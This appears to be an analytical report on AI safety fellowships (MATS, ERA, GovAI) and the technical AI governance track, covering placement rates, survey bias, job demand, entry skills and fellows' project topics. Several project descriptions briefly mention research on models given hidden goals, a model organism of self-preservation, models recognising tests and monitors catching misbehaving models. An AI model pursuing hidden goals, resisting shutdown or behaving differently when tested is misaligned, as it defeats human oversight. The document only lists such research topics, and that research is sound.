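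Percentages like these can be badly wrong if they come from people who chose to answer a survey. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes, 46% of the total, answered one. MATS reports that 78% of them were working on alignment, which is 56 people out of about 157 alumni. If none of the alumni who didn't reply worked on alignment, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. People with good news are probably more likely to reply, so the true share is probably below 78%. The 78% includes 29% who were doing independent research, and only 49% had a job or internship in the field.

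MATS later surveyed alumni about what the programme had done for them. It received 123 replies and warns that they came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni. Its summary says that the main benefits were connections and a stronger CV, and that fewer people named skills. But in the published counts, skills came first with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. The summary is correct only if the last three are combined.

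Some of that survey's employment figures are hard to believe. In one cohort, all 18 respondents supposedly worked at a leading AI company and 94% at an AI safety organisation. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its effect, which seems to be the most it can support.

Neither programme gives a placement rate for technical governance alone, and a rate from one cohort would not be very precise. If 15 of 20 fellows had jobs in the field a year later, the rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. It would take several cohorts to tell whether the hybrid track places people better or worse than the others.

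### What the fellowship itself changed

Even a perfect count of where alumni work wouldn't show how much the fellowship had helped them. Applicants already want to work in AI safety, and the programmes choose those who look most likely to succeed, so many would have found a job in the field anyway. MATS advises applicants to do research, publish it and meet people in the field before they apply, which is also what someone would do to get a job without MATS.

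MATS could use its waiting list as a rough comparison group to estimate the fellowship's effect. In summer 2026 it put 63 people on the list, all of whom had impressed at least one mentor enough to be ranked. Suppose that in two years 75% of those with offers work in AI safety, and 60% of those left on the waiting list do. That would suggest the fellowship accounts for about 15 of the 75 percentage points. The real effect might be smaller, because mentors gave higher ranks to the people they thought strongest. It might also be larger, because some people on the waiting list will have benefited from fellowships at ERA or GovAI. Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would remove the bias from mentors' rankings, though mentors might dislike it.

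For now, the best evidence that fellowships help comes from employers. They told MATS that they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong reference from a trusted colleague, and a fellowship can supply both. But employers who mainly hire people they know would hire more former fellows even if the fellows had learned nothing.

### Whether the jobs exist

80,000 Hours says that technical governance has far more open roles than people qualified to fill them, but it gives no count of vacancies, and the claim depends heavily on what "qualified" means. In MATS's interviews, employers described many talented juniors trying to enter the field and too few senior people to supervise them. An organisation with money and plenty of work may still turn down a promising beginner because nobody has time to train her. It wants someone who can choose a good research question and work with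 little help.

The two accounts are compatible if the empty posts are mostly senior. In that case, 80,000 Hours is right about the shortage, but newcomers who read the claim will be too optimistic about their own chances. More fellowships would do little for the shortage at first, since they would add junior candidates and take up senior researchers' time with mentoring. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications rose from 1,184 for summer 2024 to 2,210 for summer 2026. Potential supervisors are much scarcer than applicants, and MATS had nearly one mentor for each fellow in summer 2026.

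Pay probably explains part of the shortage. According to 80,000 Hours, the pay gap with industry widens with seniority, so it is largest for the people the field most needs as supervisors. Fellowships can introduce engineers to this work, but they can't raise government salaries. Jobs that depend on government funding or political appointments are also less secure.

MATS has a partial remedy for more experienced researchers. *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes the MATS Residency, which lasts 6 to 24 months and is based in London, Berkeley or Washington. It pays residents $155,000 to $285,000, presumably a year, to pursue their own research agendas, compared with about $92,000 for a year on the fellowship extension. The Residency may keep some good researchers out of industry, but because residents work independently, it doesn't directly give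 juniors more supervisors.

People who want to advise policymakers on technical questions may find it easier to get hired. According to 80,000 Hours, people in Washington often highly value a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning, even when the person who holds it considers it modest. The hyper-selective employers in MATS's interviews were mostly technical organisations. The cloud engineer, if she is willing to stop building things, might therefore find it easier to get a job explaining compute thresholds to a Senate committee than one designing a verification method at a research nonprofit.

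Some US government jobs require citizenship, and some, especially in military and intelligence work, require a security clearance, which is hard and slow to get. About half of MATS fellows are international, and many of them can't take the American jobs in which technical governance matters most, however well they do in the programme. A visa for the fellowship doesn't solve this, so someone without US citizenship should look early at think tanks, companies or institutes elsewhere.

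The organisations that MATS interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, because AI will do more of it. They expect to want more people with good research judgement, and already see growing demand for people who can turn technical work into action, particularly in governance. This should favour hybrid skills. These expectations are only employers' forecasts, though, and when asked how well the 2024 version of the report had held up, its author said MATS hadn't formally checked.

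Employers also told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. The extension gives employers more evidence. About three quarters of MATS fellows stay for it, and it accounts for roughly 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. Some employers would instead prefer a four-week trial, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. One of the main aims of MIRI's fellowship is to find full-time staff, and it gives the team eight weeks to observe a group that Brewer and Barnett expected to number between 5 and 20.

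A standard written evaluation from each mentor would be a cheaper improvement. Employers said academic references are of little use because every professor praises every student. They would trust a known AI safety researcher who rated a fellow's judgement, speed, writing and independence on the same scale used for every other fellow. The cloud engineer would gain more than most, because she would have no references that these employers recognise.

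## How the hybrid track differs from policy and alignment tracks

ERA trains people in all three tracks and describes them side by side, so the tracks are easiest to compare there. Fellows in ERA's technical safety stream study how to keep AI systems under human oversight and stop them behaving in harmful or unpredictable ways. Those in the governance stream study which rules and institutions could keep up with AI systems as they change. Fellows in the technical AI governance stream try to make rules work in practice by looking for ways to tell which systems a rule covers and whether developers are obeying it.

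All three tracks can study AI agents that misbehave. In summer 2026, one of ERA's technical safety fellows worked on tests that draw on recent loss-of-control incidents, presumably to see whether a model partway through misbehaving continues. A governance fellow asked who should be told when one company's agents fail. A technical AI governance fellow could have asked how an outsider would confirm that the company had reported every failure, but nobody in the cohort listed such a project.

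The comparison below draws on ERA's descriptions, MATS's track pages and the 80,000 Hours guide. These sources contain little information about which skills people gain, so the skills row is mostly inferred from the work people are expected to produce.

| | Alignment track | Policy track | Hybrid track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How can developers make a model behave as intended, and notice when it doesn't? | Who should decide, under what rules, and how can governments and companies cooperate? | How can somebody measure, check or enforce what a rule requires? |
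| Skills on entry | Machine-learning experiments, or advanced mathematics for theory | Clear reasoning and writing, often with a background in law, economics or security | Anything from deep hardware knowledge to good analysis and writing |
| Skills gained | Designing and interpreting experiments on models | Analysing institutions and writing for officials | Turning a policy aim into a specification, and anticipating how people will cheat |
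| Typical product | Paper, code or a new test | Policy memo, regulatory comment or comparative study | Technical specification, verification protocol or prototype |
| Intended user | Other researchers and companies' safety teams | Legislators, regulators and companies' policy teams | AISIs, standards bodies, auditors, chipmakers and companies' security teams |
| Likely employer | AI companies, AISIs and research nonprofits | Governments, think tanks and AI companies | Auditors, AISIs, technical regulators, think tanks and specialist nonprofits |

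ERA's descriptions of its streams partly overlap. Both technical streams include monitoring AI systems, and the governance stream includes policy options for a "security & verification backbone". As with tests of hacking ability, the difference is in how people use the result. A developer might use a monitor to catch its own model misbehaving, while a regulator might want evidence that the developer had the monitor switched on.

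In the policy track, the intended users sometimes choose the questions. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers projects other than traditional research, proposed by GovAI or its partners. The UK AI Security Institute was one of those partners in summer 2026. When users choose the questions, fellows are less likely to spend three months on something nobody wants. That risk is serious for a hybrid fellow who builds a tool for a regulator she has never met.

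### What applicants need to know already

ERA's stream descriptions don't specify any entry skills, and ERA says earlier research experience helps but isn't necessary. MATS does most of its alignment training on the Empirical track, for which it wants people whose main tool is machine-learning engineering. They must be able to run an experiment on a model, interpret the result and quickly design the next one. MATS gives education and seniority less weight there than on other tracks, and past fellows have included undergraduates. The Theory track is for people with what MATS calls "deep mathematical maturity", who work on questions about agency and trust that experiments on today's models may never settle.

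MATS gives Empirical applicants one or two standardised assessments of their research taste and technical skill, but sends applicants on every other track straight to choosing streams. This may be because the Empirical track has many more applicants to sort. It may also be easier to define the skills a beginner in alignment needs than those needed by someone who might end up attacking a chip or writing an audit procedure.

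Requirements for hybrid work depend heavily on the stream. For the Systems Security track, MATS asks for "real depth" in systems or security and careful reasoning about adversaries. Mauricio Baker's verification stream is also on that track, but its listed skills are analysis, writing, good judgement and learning quickly, along with some knowledge of the AI landscape. For Dave Banerjee's stream, MATS puts conceptual reasoning first and writing second among the skills it looks for, even though co-mentor Onni Aarne is best known for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms. A good writer with a moderate understanding of chips might therefore get into some streams that sound very technical, but programming skill without security experience might not be enough for others.

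80,000 Hours thinks nearly all technical governance jobs require people to be comfortable with numbers, follow a machine-learning paper, and explain technical subjects to non-specialists. The jobs usually require some programming too. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that being a "bridge" between technical and policy people is one of the most useful skills in this career.

Technical governance research takes many of the same skills as AI safety research, whereas policy work depends just as much on political and bureaucratic skill. 80,000 Hours adds that one substantial, widely read analysis of a specific issue can quickly establish someone as an expert. A fellowship is long enough to write one, and doing so may help a hybrid fellow more than a little extra coding practice.

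### What ERA's fellows worked on

ERA's summer 2026 cohort had seven fellows in technical safety, eight in technical governance and nine in governance. Judging by their titles, three of the eight technical governance projects were about compute. Those three covered detecting anti-refusal training, the cost of distributed reinforcement learning, and verifying what happens to the data a model caches while answering questions.

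Another three were about how models behave. One tested how well models keep secrets by giving them hidden goals in their instructions. Another was about misalignment that compounds when several AI systems interact, and the third was about the limits of judging a model by its consistency. The remaining two were legal or policy work. One produced recommendations on UK labour policy, and the other dealt with how companies should decide which risks are acceptable under the EU code of practice.

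The three behaviour projects could have been in an alignment programme, and the one on secrets has "alignment eval" in its title. *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open* advertises a programme that works on AI control, evaluation and alignment. Its recent topics include "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study it, and whether models recognise tests. In 2025, a fellow in ERA's technical governance stream also made a model organism of self-preservation.

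Titles show a project's subject better than its purpose. A test for hidden goals belongs in technical AI governance if the fellow designed it for auditors. The project on consistency arguably belongs too, because anyone writing an evaluation standard needs to know which measures are misleading. ERA says the stream covers compute governance, auditing, monitoring, hardware-enabled verification and technical standards. On a strict count, four of the eight projects fit that description: the three on compute and the one on acceptable risk. A more generous count includes seven, all but the labour project.

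Eight projects are too few to prove much, so this section also covers two earlier summers. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists nine technical governance projects, and ERA's *Our Fellows*, which covers the 2024 cohort, lists eleven.

| Subject of technical governance projects | Summer 2024 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, data centres and verification | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Model behaviour and capabilities | 4 | 4 | 3 |
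| Law, policy and effects on society | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 8 |

Some projects were hard to sort. For example, a 2024 project on experts' perceptions of AI safety is in the last group mainly because it fits the others even worse.

Over the three summers, only 5 of the 28 projects were about chips, data centres or verification, the most distinctive subjects in ERA's description. The number rose in 2026, but this could be chance. Randomly assigning the 28 projects to cohorts of the same sizes would put at least three of those five in the 2026 cohort about 12% of the time.

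Fellows in the governance stream also did this kind of work. In 2024 one of them evaluated self-destruct mechanisms for GPUs. In 2025 the stream had three such projects: one on which of the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification tools might suit AI, one on enforcing export controls, and one on China's efforts to make its own advanced lithography machines. Across those two summers, the governance stream had four projects on chips or verification, compared with two in the technical governance stream. The governance stream had none in 2026.

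The export-control project shows how the two tracks can approach the same problem. It was about expanding *qui tam* law, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. An employee who knew that her company was smuggling chips would then have a financial reason to report it. Location proofs target the same smuggling by timing a chip's replies to a server. A government could use both, since an informant may know about a disconnected chip, while a location check works even if no employee will report the smuggling.

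The project lists are also incomplete. ERA credits two of its 2024 fellows with the paper on ten ways to verify international agreements, but neither fellow's listed project was about verification. One fellow, in technical governance, worked on making models more faithful by having them run code. The other, in technical safety, studied how models make ethical decisions. ERA says several fellows take on group side projects, and the paper may have been one of these.

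### A craft or a meeting place

Technical AI governance can be seen as a craft with its own problems. For example, the designer of a verification method has to convince a party that expects cheating while protecting the other party's secrets. Alignment researchers don't usually have this problem, because they can examine the model directly. A lawyer can write down what both parties need but may not be able to tell whether a proposed method provides it.

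*Techies Wanted* makes a similar argument about technology that reduces a policy's downsides. If a government restricted the publication of model weights, researchers who study the internals of models would have fewer models to study. Engineers could build a platform that let these researchers run experiments without downloading the weights. *Techies Wanted* argues that this work suits only people who understand what the policy is for, because others could easily slip into similar work that doesn't help. An engineer might spend months making the platform faster for ordinary users and never give researchers access to the model's internal states.

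A policy project described in MATS's *Lucid Computing* is a clear example of hybrid work. The fellow studies which export-control and compute rules would become enforceable if hardware could verify how people use it, and what evidence a regulator would need. This requires knowing both how hardware attestation can fail and what an agency must prove before it can punish a company.

The other view is that the track is a meeting place for people from two established fields. ERA invites projects that "sit between established technical and policy research areas", which is consistent with this. A machine-learning researcher and a lawyer in the same stream may each do roughly what they would have done elsewhere, but they will talk to each other. The fellow testing for hidden goals could learn from the lawyer what the EU can demand of a company, and the lawyer could learn how easily a test result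 changes with the instructions. But ERA's fellows already share an office, so they would get much the same benefit if they were in different streams.

Fewer of the hybrid track's projects need technical and policy knowledge at once than its name suggests, which weakens the case for treating it as a separate craft. The three compute projects from 2026 are mostly engineering done for policy reasons. The project on acceptable risk is a better example of hybrid work because it needs both law and statistics.

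A 2025 benchmark for testing whether models comply with the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination, is another example of hybrid work. Building such a test requires knowing which answers would break the law, such as steering families towards different neighbourhoods because of their race, and writing prompts that could draw out those answers and rules for scoring them. The fellow who worked on it already had degrees in law and electrical engineering, so ERA had found someone with both legal and technical training rather than providing it in eight weeks.

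Work on verification and evaluation standards requires a distinct combination of technical and legal skill, because a mistake on either side can make the whole result useless. ERA's stream has so far mainly brought technical and governance people together, since most of its 28 projects could have gone into one of the other two streams.

### Shallow in both

Someone who divides ten weeks between two fields may end up mediocre at both. An alignment fellow spends the whole time running experiments, and a lawyer has spent years reading statutes, so an employer who wants either skill can hire a specialist. This risk is greatest for beginners. If technical governance research requires many of the same skills as AI safety research, they will compete for technical governance jobs with more practiced alignment fellows.

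The usual reply is that many of the jobs don't need much technical depth. 80,000 Hours says this of advising government decision-makers in particular, and *Techies Wanted* has a supporting anecdote about an influential policymaker who didn't know that fine-tuning a model takes only a small fraction of the compute needed to train it originally. Learning this apparently persuaded the policymaker to favour restrictions on publishing some models' weights, since it means many more people can afford to remove a published model's safeguards.

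The story is second-hand, but the fact behind it is easy to check. By the 6ND formula, fine-tuning a model with 4×10^11 parameters on a billion tokens takes 2.4×10^21 FLOP. If the developer pretrained the model on 1.5×10^13 tokens, the fine-tuning takes 1/15,000 of the pretraining compute. A person with modest technical training can work this out and explain it to a politician.

This is a good defence of hiring people with modest technical skills, but a weaker one of the fellowships. A software engineer already has enough technical knowledge for many advisory jobs, but she lacks practical knowledge of government, which the fellowships mostly don't provide.

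The reply also fails for people who design the mechanisms. A government that relies on a detector may stop looking for other evidence, so a detector that a hostile operator can fool may be worse than none, and someone on the project has to know enough to attack it properly. Specialists can divide the work, but the team still needs someone who can tell when the engineers have solved a different problem from the one the lawyers described.

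The objection applies least to people who arrive with real expertise in one field, since a chip designer who spends ten weeks learning about export law keeps that expertise. It applies most to students who haven't specialised yet. ERA accepts undergraduates, and they did two of the three compute projects in summer 2026, though one had already studied side channels in a university hardware-security laboratory. 80,000 Hours advises people to try technical work, a policy internship and a job in industry to find out what suits them. It also suggests gaining deeper expertise in a subject such as hardware or information security. For a student, that is probably a safer plan than trying to learn some engineering and some law at the same time.

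### The parts that take longest to learn

Hardware security is the hardest part of technical AI governance to learn from either a policy or a machine-learning background. Most policy researchers would have to learn the engineering from the beginning. Machine-learning researchers have only a limited advantage, because they usually use chips through several layers of software. They can train a large model without dealing with the chip's firmware, its secret keys or the current in its power cable, all of which someone with physical access might attack.

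*Techies Wanted* lists the most useful backgrounds for work on compute governance mechanisms, including chip design, secure hardware, distributed systems and cryptography. It adds that people can make many important contributions with purely technical work, although those who design whole regulatory frameworks probably need to understand policy too. Strong candidates for MATS's Systems Security track, where machine-learning expertise is only a bonus, have come from chip design, companies' security teams and government security work. MATS seems to think a security engineer can learn enough machine learning during the project, but it makes no similar allowance for a machine-learning engineer who knows nothing about security.

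Other parts are easier to enter with a background in only one area. An alignment researcher who writes evaluation standards already knows how to run the tests and mainly has to learn how a regulator would use the results. According to *Techies Wanted*, people can also learn the necessary experimental design in the social sciences, so a psychologist might do well. Information security includes vetting staff and guarding buildings, which often requires no software engineering, so someone who has vetted employees for a defence ministry could help protect model weights.

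Few of the people in ERA's technical governance stream seem to have a hardware background. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* describes ten people in the stream and mentions no jobs in chip design or security engineering, though one fellow was interested in hardware-enabled mechanisms. The stream's two research managers also specialise in other areas. According to ERA, one has worked on transparency and on monitoring models' written reasoning, and the other studies hazard analysis and risk modelling.

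ERA has a separate residency for security and hardware, called FASR. Its six research managers include a robotics engineer with embedded systems experience and a researcher who builds data-centre tools for verifying AI agreements. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised the residency as hands-on research and engineering. Hardware specialists will probably learn more there, with managers who know the subject, than among fellows working on labour policy and model behaviour. But if they all go to the residency, the technical AI governance stream will lose the people whose work is least common in the other two streams. MATS made a similar split when it dropped its Technical Governance track and put the hardware work under Systems Security, so an engineer who wants to work on chips may now have to look for programmes without "governance" in their names.
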